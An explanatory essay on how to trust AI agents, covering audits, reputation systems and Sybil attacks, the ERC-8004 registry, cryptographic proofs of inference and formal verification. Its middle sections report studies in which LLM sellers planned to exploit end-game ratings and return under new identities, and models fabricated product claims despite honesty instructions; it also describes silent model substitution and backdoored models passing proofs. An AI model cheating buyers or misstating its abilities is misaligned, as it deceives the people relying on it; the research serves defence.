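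Most outside assessment of leading models is still voluntary. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, makes large developers publish how they manage serious risks, but as passed it didn't require an independent audit. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe its approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while giving public bodies the power to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. According to Singer and colleagues, California still needs to strengthen the network of evaluators on which such checks depend. (That network is small. Two people who worked on the report with Singer have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI.)

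The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would have outside experts judge whether a developer's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. One argument for the bill is that it would create a market for this work, which would draw engineers and auditors into independent jobs (Fortune, 2026). Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, have pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

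International commitments are weaker. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which leading developers made in 2024, include outside evaluations of their models, but the commitments are voluntary and carry no legal penalty.

Compulsory audits would largely remove the selection problem that Edelman found. Every developer would be audited, so careless ones couldn't opt out and there would be no advantage in advertising participation. Compulsory audits would also make it harder for a company to punish a critical evaluator by refusing access. But CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) cautions that evaluations that measure what assessors want to know remain notoriously difficult to build. For example, a law requiring Apollo to deliver a report on Opus 4.6 would not make the preliminary tests more informative.

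## Can ratings from other users and agents be relied on?

The cheapest audit that Brundage and colleagues propose would cost at least $300,000, more than most makers of shopping agents could afford. Ratings from past users cost almost nothing to collect, and they describe real purchases rather than tests. But unlike an auditor, who has a reputation to protect, a rater can be anybody, including the agent's own maker.

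### From reports to a score

Suppose that past users have filed r good reports and s bad ones about an agent. The *beta reputation* formula, which Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed in 2002, estimates the chance that the agent will perform next time as

(r + 1)/(r + s + 2)

The formula follows from Bayes' rule if every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely before the first report. A new agent therefore scores 0.5. An agent with 9 good reports and 1 bad one scores 10/12, or about 0.83, which is enough for the capped laptop purchase but not for the uncapped one. With no bad reports, an agent needs 49 good ones to exceed 0.98. The 3/n rule required about 150 clean purchases for the same threshold because it gives a cautious limit, while the beta formula gives a best estimate.

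Suppose the maker of the agent with 10 reports files 90 false good ones. The score rises to 100/102, or about 0.98, which is just above the threshold for the uncapped purchase. If the agent's real p is 0.83, each principal who believes the score loses an average of 150 euros per purchase (0.83 × 20 − 0.17 × 980).

EigenTrust, which three Stanford researchers designed in 2003 for file-sharing networks, weights each member's ratings by that member's own standing. Each member divides one unit of trust among the members it has had good dealings with. A member's standing is the sum of the shares it receives, each multiplied by the giver's standing. Since every standing depends on the others, a computer starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the numbers barely change.

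A ring of false accounts that praise only each other would keep any trust that reached it. EigenTrust therefore returns a fixed share of all trust, at every step, to a few members chosen in advance. Suppose it returns 20 per cent, and honest members mistakenly give the ring 1 per cent of all trust at each step. The ring's share settles at 4 per cent, because 0.8 × (4 + 1) = 4, however many accounts it has. The weakness is that everyone has to rely on somebody's choice of those few members.

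### Ways to cheat

In a *Sybil attack*, someone creates many false identities to distort a rating. In *collusion*, separate parties trade praise, which is harder to detect because each may also have genuine customers. Both methods can also be used to lower a rival's rating, so a bad rating is weaker evidence than a bad test result, which an agent has little reason to fake.

An agent can also discard a bad identity. With 1 good report and 9 bad ones it scores 2/12, or about 0.17, but under a new name it scores 0.5 again. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). If a community treats newcomers as well as established members, anyone can cheat and come back as a newcomer without losing anything. The community therefore has to treat newcomers worse at first, by enough that a cheat loses at least as much by starting again as it can gain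 by cheating. Friedman and Resnick proved that, in their model, no other arrangement sustains significantly more cooperation.

Honest newcomers have to do this unpaid work too. If an agent could steal 980 euros and established agents earn 2 euros per purchase, a newcomer would have to work without pay for 490 purchases before theft stopped being worthwhile. The 80-euro cap would reduce that to 40 purchases. An entry fee has the same effect but shuts out honest agents that can't afford it. Friedman and Resnick also considered free pseudonyms that nobody can replace, which would protect privacy while making a bad record permanent.

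The hardest attack to detect uses a record earned honestly. A dishonest agent could make 49 honest purchases, reach a score above 0.98, and then steal the next buyer's 980 euros. All 49 ratings would be true, so a filter for false ones wouldn't help. People do something similar. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites research on eBay which found that negative feedback rose 44 per cent before sellers left the site. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns of a milder version, in which an agent accepts only simple, low-risk tasks, so its record is little evidence of how it would handle difficult ones.

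### ERC-8004 in practice

Every rating under ERC-8004 is public, so researchers can look for these attacks in a working system. The standard went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026, and on the BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains a few days later. Its identity registry gives each agent a number and can link to a file describing the agent's services. Its reputation registry stores ratings, and its validation registry is meant to record independent checks of an agent's work.

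For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xihan Xiong of Imperial College London and five colleagues collected every registration and rating on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They also fetched the linked files, calculated what each rating had cost to submit, and searched for payments to the agents. They found no working validation registry, so the safeguard meant for large jobs didn't exist yet.

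| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings without proof of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Rated agents with only flagged ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
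| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registrations were placeholders. On Ethereum, 53 per cent had no link to a file. The researchers counted the services that agents declared but did not establish that they worked, so the share of live agents could be lower than the table shows.

To find Sybils, the researchers identified who first sent money to each reviewer's account and flagged reviewers who shared a funder. A shared funder doesn't prove a shared owner, because a platform that gives its users their first few cents would produce the same pattern. But the largest groups also moved through long lists of agents and reused the same scores and labels, which looks more like software than independent customers.

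If the flagged ratings were removed, 84 per cent of rated agents on Ethereum would still have at least one rating, compared with 22 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 13 per cent on Base. The remaining ratings may not be genuine either, since almost no ratings came with evidence that the reviewer had dealt with the agent. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ones typically raised the score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain, so self-praise can't explain all the flagged ratings.

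The scores are also easy to move. The registry accepts almost any number and can return a plain average. One agent had 1,552 ratings that averaged 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average down to zero. Limiting ratings to 100 would prevent this but not much else. An agent with n ratings that average m needs

n × (90 − m)/(100 − 90)

false ratings of 100 to reach an average of 90. With four ratings that average 85, that is two. The median agent needed only one, which cost a quarter of a cent on Base.

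Even honest reviewers can make the average rating meaningless by using different scales or units. Some used the label "review" for scores out of 5 and others for scores out of 100, and hundreds of entries on Base recorded an agent's revenue in dollars.

The study doesn't show that anyone lost money by believing a false rating, and the sums were small. The median agent on Base with traceable payments had received 70 cents. The standard's designers also never recommended the raw average. They warn in the specification that it is vulnerable to Sybils, and they expect outside services to select trustworthy reviewers, but the researchers found that no system for rating the reviewers had emerged.

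A second study, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* by OB-David, a member of Ethereum's research forum, reached a similar conclusion about activity. It reports that about 95 per cent of the 34,019 agents on Ethereum by 9 June had no recorded client, and that agents rarely rated each other. One reader replied that agents may do most of their business off the blockchain. That is plausible, but a principal can't consult unpublished ratings.

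### How the rules changed

Earlier drafts of the standard were stricter. The August 2025 draft, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), required an agent to authorise each client's feedback when it accepted the job. Another draft before the launch, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, kept a signed authorisation and restricted scores to between 0 and 100. By January 2026, the standard had dropped both rules. That version, described in ChaosChain's *ERC-8004 Trustless Agents Reference Implementation*, accepts negative numbers and leaves spam to outside filters.

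The authorisation rule would have stopped strangers from lowering a rival's score, but an agent could still have authorised 90 false clients. The rule would also have let a bad agent avoid clients who might criticise it. The limit on scores was useful and would be easy to restore.

The weaknesses were still a concern in October 2026, when *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposed a payment system to contain the losses. By then, more than 550,000 agents had registered in blockchain-based markets. The ERC-8004 study recommends six remedies of its own for a future revision.

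### Agents that overstate their abilities

A principal who finds no believable ratings may fall back on an agent's description of itself. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) points out that the card an A2A agent uses to list its skills has no field for how often the agent succeeds, what evidence supports its claims, or when those claims expire.

Mittal compares the result to the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones offer an average price, so owners of good cars withdraw and the average quality falls. Similarly, a maker that pays for careful testing publishes the same card as one that doesn't, and earns nothing extra. The argument is theoretical, and Mittal doesn't measure whether this has happened.

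In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) asked six models to estimate their chances of solving each of 93 programming tasks. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's estimates averaged 92.9 per cent and GPT-5.2's averaged 63.2 per cent, but each solved 80.6 per cent of the tasks. Nothing in the request rewarded exaggeration, so these were probably sincere mistakes.

Fradkin and Krishnan then used the forecasts to simulate auctions. They converted each forecast into the price at which the model would break even on average if the forecast were right and each failure carried a $2 penalty. Leaving out computing costs, that price in dollars is 2 × (1 − p)/p, where p is the forecast probability of success. It is 15 cents for a p of 0.929 and $1.16 for a p of 0.632. The buyers' maximum prices ranged from zero to one dollar. Gemini won about 85 per cent of its auctions and GPT-5.2 about 5 per cent, although they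 were equally good at the work.

When the researchers gave each model a summary of its past results, its forecasts improved, but its auction profits hardly changed. A record can therefore make an agent's description of itself more accurate. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may assess themselves more accurately.

### Simulated markets

Lei and colleagues tested whether AI agents would discover the classic ways to cheat a rating system. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, played all the buyers and sellers. A seller earned $4 from a high-quality item advertised honestly and $6 from a low-quality item advertised as high-quality. Buyers learned an item's quality after paying and then left a thumbs up or thumbs down.

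Nobody told the sellers to cheat, but when the researchers questioned them before they acted, every seller planned to exploit the end of the game, when bad ratings could no longer hurt it. 63 per cent also planned to return under a new identity. They cheated far less often than these plans might suggest, with misdescribed items making up about 13 per cent of sales. That fell to about 3 per cent when sellers could also put down a deposit that they would lose if a buyer proved them wrong.

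The amount of cheating depended heavily on the set-up. In a version where sellers could also message each other and faced financial pressure, misdescribed sales fell from 46 per run to fewer than 10, even without deposits. Each version was run only five times, so the experiment is better evidence that models can find these tricks than of how often they would use them.

Ratings can also fail to restrain an AI seller because the seller does not connect its lost sales with its lies. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four older models wrote product listings in competition with other sellers. Even when told to be honest, they fabricated claims, such as "fully waterproof", at rates of 63 to 80 per cent.

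Complaints lowered a seller's rating, which reduced its sales, but this alone barely changed what the models wrote. Fabrication fell substantially only when software also reminded a model to reconsider its behaviour after its rating had dropped. Makers could build in such a reminder, but dishonest ones have no reason to. They would still lose sales, so ratings can influence a maker even if they don't influence its model.

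### Updates and copies

A restaurant may keep its old reviews after changing chefs, and AI agents' ratings go out of date in the same way much more often. Suppose an agent has 990 good reports and no bad ones when an update lowers its real p to 0.9. After another 100 purchases, it has 1,080 good reports and 10 bad ones, and the formula still gives 0.99. The score would not fall below 0.98 until about 236 purchases after the update. By then, principals would have lost nearly 19,000 euros in total, at an average loss of 80 euros per purchase.

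Discarding the old reports at every update has the opposite drawback. An agent that collects 20 ratings between updates can score at most 21/22, or about 0.95, which is too low to qualify for the uncapped purchase. Gradually reducing the weight of old reports is a compromise, but it also makes a bad agent's old negative reports count for less. And a principal can't discard reports about an earlier version if the maker replaces the model without telling anyone.

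A record can also become unreliable when the identity it belongs to is sold. ERC-8004 identities are tokens that their owners can transfer, so a thief could buy an identity with a good record instead of making 49 purchases to build one.

If 10,000 people use agents built on the same model with the same tools, a new user can learn from all their reports without waiting for their own agent to build up a record. But these agents also share faults, so once scammers find a page that fools one, it will probably fool the others. A loss that looks rare in the old reports can then suddenly happen to thousands of users.

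Shared faults also make ratings less reliable when the reviewers are AI agents. Mittal notes that agents with similar training and prompts tend to make the same mistakes, so a large majority can be confidently wrong together. If 90 copies of an agent all miss a forged receipt, they will file 90 good reports that provide little more evidence than one. Unlike a Sybil attack, this can happen when all the accounts belong to different, honest people.

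When agents delegate work, it is harder to assign blame for mistakes. In Mittal's example, three agents work in sequence and each is right 85 per cent of the time, so the final answer is right only about 61 per cent of the time, assuming their errors are independent. A principal that sees only a wrong final answer will probably give a bad rating to the agent it hired, even if the third agent made the mistake.

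### Which repairs would help?

The ERC-8004 researchers recommend fixed scales, a limit on each reviewer's influence, and a median or trimmed average instead of a plain average, which would prevent a single absurd rating from ruining a score. These measures are easy to implement and worth adopting, but they don't stop Sybil attacks. An attacker with many fake accounts can control a median by supplying more than half the ratings. The average rated agent on Base has 4.3 ratings, and five false ones would outnumber those for less than two cents.

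Requiring proof of payment would exclude reviewers who never bought anything, but not a maker that buys from its own agent, since it would get the money back, minus any fees. If a marketplace took 2 per cent of each sale, 1,000 euros of fake purchases would cost the maker 20 euros. That would deter only a maker that hoped to steal less than 20 euros.

Another proposal is to group reviewers by who funded their accounts and limit each group's influence. This would have caught much of what the study flagged, though attackers could then fund their accounts separately. Stronger identity checks would be harder to evade but would reduce reviewers' privacy. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* warns that anyone can already link a client's ratings and infer its trading patterns.

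*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* would link an agent's identities on different blockchains and keep its penalties even if the owner removed a link. This would make it harder to escape a bad record on one blockchain while keeping a good one on another. An owner could presumably still abandon the whole linked identity and start over, so newcomers would still have to earn trust.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests replacing the single score with signed credentials for particular skills, such as translating legal documents, to counter agents that build a record on easy tasks. The record then covers the skill the contract requires, but the principal has to trust whoever issues the credentials. Mittal wants claims to expire after a set time or when the model changes, and wants principals to occasionally set tasks whose answers they already know. These tasks can reveal an unannounced update if the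 agent doesn't recognise them as tests.

Yang and colleagues consider a marketplace that receives complaints but can't check the products. Their rule ignores complaints up to the rate that honest sellers receive by mistake. Beyond that, it penalises highly rated sellers more severely, because buyers scrutinise them less. In simulation, honest sellers kept all their sales, compared with 96 per cent under beta reputation. The rule works only if most sellers are nearly honest and complaints are informative, so many false complaints could defeat it.

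AgentValve limits how much thieves can steal by using a false reputation. Each participant extends a fixed amount of credit to others it trusts, and a payment to a stranger has to pass along a chain of this credit. If honest participants have extended a total of 20 euros of credit to a group of thieves, at most 20 euros of honest participants' payments to the group can be at risk at any moment, however many identities the thieves create. A payment ties up credit until the buyer gives feedback, and the credit can be reused only if the feedback is good.

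Zhang and colleagues tested the design with up to 10,000 false identities, and the losses stayed within the limit. Approving a typical payment cost between 4 and 21 cents, which is reasonable when buying a laptop but not for a job worth 70 cents. The design also requires everyone to assume that a set of founding members is honest. A new provider can't receive payments through the network until someone extends it credit, so it first pays a fee to a founder, much like the dues Friedman and Resnick described.

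## What can cryptography prove about an AI system?

A rating belongs to an agent's name, which can stay the same while the provider changes the model behind it. Suppose a customer pays for answers from a large model that cost the provider 4 US cents each to produce, while a smaller model could produce them for 1 cent each. Qu, Sun and colleagues warn in *zkGPT* that providers may use smaller models to cut costs and deceive their users. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that a routing service could also switch models to save money, or an attacker could alter the text on its way to the customer. Customers can't reliably detect a switch to a smaller model by reading the answers, because a small model's answers are often good too.

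### Signatures

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The provider signs each answer with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the private key's holder signed that exact text.

How much a digital signature helps depends on whom the customer suspects. If the customer buys through a reseller, the model's developer can sign the prompt, the answer and the model's name together. The reseller then can't pass off a small model's answer as the large model's, because it doesn't have the developer's key. But the developer can still sign a false name. The newsletter aneralabs observes that a signed response proves only that the provider signed it, unless something ties the signature to the whole environment in which the model ran. Publishing a *hash* of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes, doesn't solve this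 either, because it doesn't show that those weights answered a particular request.

### Signed mandates for purchases

When an agent spends money, the shop and the bank need the shopper's signature. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), launched in September 2025, uses signed statements called *mandates*. If the shopper is present, the agent fills a cart, the shop signs its contents and price, and the shopper approves it by signing a Cart Mandate. To let the agent buy later without them, the shopper signs an Intent Mandate, which might specify a laptop, a maximum price of 1,000 euros and a deadline. The bank or card network also receives a Payment Mandate, which records that an agent took part and whether the shopper was present.

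These signatures can settle some disputes. A shop can produce the mandate if the shopper denies ordering anything, and a shopper whose agent paid 1,200 euros can show that the limit was 1,000. But a fake shop can sign its cart with its own valid key. If it offers the laptop for 980 euros, the purchase meets every condition in the mandate, so the signatures prove that the shopper authorised it, but not that it was wise. A mandate also doesn't prove which model made the choice. If the agent's maker had switched to a cheaper model that misses more fake shops, the signatures would still be valid.

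Stricter terms in an authorisation help limit what an agent can do, but only if somebody enforces them. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) describes an authorisation that caps each payment, allows 20 requests an hour during the day, sets a minimum trust score for trading partners and expires after three months. In Kroehl's network, software checks each action against the authorisation and signs a verdict, but whoever relies on the verdict decides whether to act on it.

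### Tamper-evident logs

The customer who suspects a substitution might ask to see the provider's records. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a hash of the entry before it. If the provider changes entry 500, entry 501 no longer matches, and the provider would have to rewrite every later entry to hide the change. A customer who has kept the latest hash would still notice. Many logs also combine their hashes repeatedly in pairs until one remains. The provider can then prove that a record is in a log of a million by supplying about 20 hashes, because 2^20 is about a million.

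However, the provider can write "large model" beside an answer from the small one, and the log will preserve the false entry. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that a log shows that a call to an AI model happened, but not which weights served it. The log is still of some use against a dishonest provider, because if a former employee reveals the substitution a year later, the provider can't quietly correct the false entries. Kroehl's system also has both parties sign each record, so neither can invent a transaction alone.

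### Hardware attestation, step by step

To connect an answer to the software that produced it, the customer can use evidence from the chip. Some processors and AI chips can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner normally can't read or alter. *Hardware attestation* is a signed statement by such a chip about which software it is running. In the substitution case, it could work like this:

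1. The chip's manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip and certifies the matching public key.
2. The provider starts its software in the protected area, and the chip computes a hash of that software, called the *measurement*. The software loads the weights and stops unless their hash matches the large model's.
3. The customer sends a random number. The chip signs a report that contains this number, the measurement and a public key for an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area.
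4. The customer checks the certificate, the signature and the random number, and compares the measurement with the one it expects.
5. The customer sends its prompt over the encrypted connection and receives the answer the same way.

The random number prevents the provider from reusing an old report, and the connection prevents it from showing a report from one machine while answering from another.

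The measurement is just a string of digits, so the customer has to know which software it belongs to. If the provider publishes its code, an expert can confirm that the software checks the weights and can work out the correct measurement. Otherwise the customer has to rely on whoever approved the software. In Anthropic's design for confidential inference, a server that manages the keys ultimately determines whether an environment is trusted. Anthropic is exploring arrangements in which other parties validate the code and manage independent key servers, which would matter to a customer who distrusts the provider itself.

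Attestation adds little delay. Zhu, Yin and colleagues found in 2024 that the protected mode on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, slowed most typical language-model requests by less than 7 per cent. But attestation leaves a large *trusted base*, meaning everything the customer must still take on trust after the check succeeds. This includes the chip's manufacturer, the software inside the protected area and the physical security of the machine.

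### Attacks on secure chips

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the security firm Synkhronix published TEE.fail, a physical attack on recent Intel and AMD server processors. They attached a device, built for less than $1,000, to the connection between a processor and its memory, and recovered secret keys from what they observed. With a key from an Intel machine, they could forge attestation reports that passed the normal checks. They also showed that the attack undermines the protected mode of Nvidia's AI chips, which depends on the processor beside them. WireTap and Battering RAM, two similar attacks on older memory, had appeared a few weeks earlier.

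Intel and AMD replied that their protections are not designed to stop attacks that require physical access. Nvidia's white paper on the H100 also puts sophisticated physical attacks out of scope, according to noze.

That reply is reasonable for a customer who fears remote hackers, but much less reassuring for one who suspects the provider, which may own the building where the machine sits. At a saving of 3 cents per answer, a $1,000 device would pay for itself after about 33,000 substituted answers. The provider could then use one stolen key to sign false reports for many servers until the manufacturer revoked it. Attestation is stronger evidence when the provider rents its machines from a large cloud company, because the provider would need help from someone there.

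### A zero-knowledge proof of one answer

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the chip. It can show that the model with a given fingerprint produced a given output from a given prompt, without revealing the model's weights. In November 2026, researchers at Anthropic, EPFL, MIT and StarkWare released FlashProve, a prototype that does this for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. That model has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports how long the main steps take.

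1. The provider converts the model to whole-number arithmetic. Ordinary models round their calculations slightly differently on different hardware, but a proof requires exactly one correct result.
2. The provider computes a *commitment*, a fingerprint that ties it to these weights without revealing them. This takes about 39 minutes, once per model, and covers roughly 16 million requests.
3. The provider runs the model on the customer's prompt and commits to the intermediate results as well.
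4. The provider's software answers random mathematical questions about those results. It masks its replies with random numbers, so the customer learns nothing about the weights.
5. The customer checks the replies. For a request of 1,024 tokens, the proof is about 18.8 megabytes, and checking it takes 17 to 21 seconds on an ordinary processor.

A simple example shows why a few random questions can replace a repeat of the whole calculation. Language models spend most of their time multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose the provider claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns. Repeating the multiplication in the usual way takes 125 billion small multiplications. Instead, the customer can choose a random column of numbers, r, and test whether

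A × (B × r) = C × r

which takes only 75 million. If even one entry of C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a proof system whose basic arithmetic works with remainders after division by a prime of about 2.1 billion. With random numbers from that range, a wrong C would pass this test at most about once in 2.1 billion attempts. The provider must commit to C before it learns r, because otherwise it could choose errors that cancel out. Real systems use more elaborate tests of the same kind, which also work when the customer doesn't have the matrices.

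### How much of the answer does the proof cover?

By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the model's top choice after the text so far. If the provider substituted a small model, it would often choose the same token. If it did so 80 per cent of the time, a single check would catch the substitution with probability 0.2, and the customer would need about 14 checks at different points in the answer for a 95 per cent chance of catching it. FlashProve can also check every token of a reply, but against a looser standard. It doesn't check the random choices that models usually make between likely words, and a reply that the provider cut short still passes.

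Solberg's system, Sable, covers all the tokens, the random choices made in generating them and the point where the answer stops. But it isn't zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal a model's weights, so it suits models whose weights are already public. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes work on proofs that cover a whole reply and keep the weights secret.

### What a proof costs

Proving times have fallen quickly. *DiFR* (2025) cites two earlier systems, and *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) gives times for a small model on an ordinary processor. The entries in the table are only roughly comparable because the hardware and text lengths differ.

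| System | Model | Parameters | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2 | 13 billion | 803 seconds per pass through the model |
| General-purpose compiler (2025) | Llama 2 | 7 billion | 2,646 seconds per token |
| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2 Large | 0.8 billion | 526 seconds for 16 tokens |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | about 1 second per 110 tokens |

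Solberg calculates that Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token. A Sable proof still takes 41 to 50 times as long as generating the answer, and costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. FlashProve requires about 72 times as much computing as running the model normally, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested.

The customer can collect answers and then demand complete proofs for only a random sample. If the provider substituted the small model in one answer in ten, 29 proofs would expose it with a probability of about 95 per cent. At one proof per 1,000 answers, 29 proofs would be spread over 29,000 answers, by which time the provider would have saved about $87. If each proof took 72 to 94 times as much computing as an answer, the checks would add 7 to 9 per cent to the provider's computing. A provider that can recognise a test gains nothing, since the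 customer picks the sample after the answers have arrived. The customer must count a missing proof as a failure, or the provider could claim a technical fault whenever it had cheated.

Exact arithmetic also changes the model slightly. Sable's whole-number version of Qwen2.5 chooses the same next token as the ordinary version at 86.3 per cent of positions and predicts text somewhat less well. FlashProve's version differs from the ordinary one at 6.8 and 9.4 per cent of positions in two sets of texts. A customer who wants the proof may therefore have to accept a slightly worse model.

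Nobody can buy this protection for Anthropic's models yet. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy FlashProve, which its developers describe as intermediate progress. The start-up Attestable announced its own proofs of model answers in August 2026. According to noze, these proofs handle up to 16,000 tokens, and the company labels its published speeds as alpha results.

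A cryptographic proof still depends on a few things that have to be taken on trust. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that their protocol works as intended. But according to Pogorelec, they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the program people run all match.

### Cheaper checks

Some methods prove less but use far fewer computing resources. *TOPLOC* stores a record of a model's internal activity, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In its tests, it detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. But the checker needs a copy of the weights, so a customer couldn't use the method on a closed model without help from someone who had them.

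*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to all its intermediate results, then reveals those along one path through the network. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds and the check takes about 12. A full zkLLM proof for a model with 7 billion parameters takes 388 seconds. But the provider also has to reveal the weights along the path, and checking one path can miss a change elsewhere in the network.

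Customers who already use cryptography to hide their prompts from the provider may be able to verify inference with little extra computation. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes a method that is about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method for a single pass, but it gives a different guarantee.

These weaker checks may be enough for the customer in the example. Replacing a whole model changes the numbers almost everywhere, so it is much easier to detect than a small, careful alteration.

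### Which model did the provider commit to?

A cryptographic proof can tie an answer to a fingerprint of a model's weights, but the customer still needs to know which model that fingerprint belongs to. If the weights are public, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and compare. If the model is closed, a dishonest provider could commit to a small model from the start and claim it was a larger one. Every proof would still be valid, but the customer would learn only that the same model had produced each answer.

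An outside evaluator could close this gap by testing the model through the same proof system and including its fingerprint in the published results. *AViD Workshop 2026*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, says one reason to develop such proofs is that they would let a user or auditor check whether the running model is the one that third parties evaluated. The customer would still rely on the evaluator's judgement. Developers could also use the same check to detect insider tampering with their models.

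The proof also covers only the model, so a provider could weaken the prompts, memory and tools around it without changing the weights. Attestation can cover more of this software, but it requires trusting the chip.

### Faithful evidence about a bad model

All these methods prove integrity, meaning that a message, record or calculation is what it is claimed to be, but they don't prove that the model is good. If a company committed to a loan classifier with an undetectable backdoor, it could produce a valid proof for every decision, including loans approved through the backdoor. Hu and Rong write that cryptographic proof can expose incorrect results and some lies but doesn't directly solve misaligned goals. Proving what a model will do on future prompts is a separate, harder problem.

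Proof of integrity can still determine whether a shopper should rely on an agent. Suppose a shopping agent has a p of 0.99 with the large model and 0.95 with the small one, and the shopper thinks there is a 50% chance that the small model has been substituted for the large one. The average is 0.97, which is too low for the uncapped laptop purchase. Proof that the large model is running raises it to 0.99, which is high enough. But the 0.99 has to come from other evidence, such as tests. If the large model had been trained to favour a fake shop, the proof would show only that this harmful model was running.

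Similarly, a proof about the physical world can be valid even when the measurements behind it are wrong. The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), a research centre announced on 9 November 2026 with a £2.4 million grant from the British research funding agency ARIA, aims to let AI agents with no shared history check each other's claims. In its example, a manufacturer's agent is looking for a supplier, and a supplier's agent claims to have a small carbon footprint and sound finances. A zero-knowledge proof could show that the supplier's recorded emissions add up to less than a limit without revealing the confidential records. But if a faulty meter reads 20 per cent too low, the proof will still be valid even though the total is wrong. CCTI therefore also plans to bind data to its sources, which would show which meter a reading came from, though somebody would still have to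 check that the meter was accurate.

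## Can a mathematical proof guarantee how an AI system will behave?

Cryptography can show which model answered a request, but not how that model will handle the next one. *Formal verification* tries to prove mathematically that a system has some property for every possible input, including untested ones. After 300 trials without a failure, the 3/n rule still allows a failure rate of up to 1 per cent. A valid proof rules out every violation of the property it covers, but other kinds of failure remain possible.

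For example, a robo-adviser, a program that invests its users' money, should offer cautious users only low-risk portfolios. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, write this as a formula, which in simplified form is

for every x: RiskAverse(x) → LowRisk(f(x))

Here x is what the user enters, f(x) is the recommendation, and the arrow means "if … then". A program called a solver looks for a value of x that breaks the rule. It either finds one, proves that none exists, or runs out of time. The absolute reliability that Tausch and colleagues attribute to verification applies only to the property in the formula, so the verified adviser could still put every cautious user into a low-risk fund with ruinous fees.

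### A network with two neurons

Suppose a shop uses a tiny neural network to set its delivery fee. The input x is the number of days until the customer wants the laptop, anywhere from 0 to 10. One neuron computes a charge for rushing and the other a charge for storage, and the fee in euros is their sum:

y = max(0, 6 − x) + max(0, x − 2)

The shop wants a proof that the fee never exceeds 10 euros.

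1. The solver bounds each neuron separately. The rush charge is at most 6 and the storage charge at most 8, so the fee is at most 14. This is true but too loose, because no x makes both charges large at once.
2. The solver splits the range in half. If x is between 0 and 5, the charges are at most 6 and 3. If x is between 5 and 10, they are at most 1 and 8.
3. The fee is therefore at most 9 in both halves, which proves the property for every x, including all the fractions of a day that no tester would try.

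If the shop had asked for a limit of 7 euros, the solver would have found a counterexample at x = 10, where the fee is 8 euros.

Many leading tools combine bounding and splitting in this way, but the number of splits makes this difficult. Each neuron of this kind is either at zero or above it, so two neurons have at most 4 combinations, but 300 could have more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. Good bounds let a tool rule out most combinations without examining each one.

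### What current tools attempt

The developers of these tools compete every year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the tasks, which included the following:

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | the drone settles into a stable state |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | tiny changes to a picture don't change its label |
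| Lifetime of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | the estimate stays in an expected range, or moves in the right direction |
| Database and video-streaming tools | 33,000–37 million | errors stay within bounds, or a larger input gives a larger output |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | changes to between one pixel and the whole picture don't change its label |

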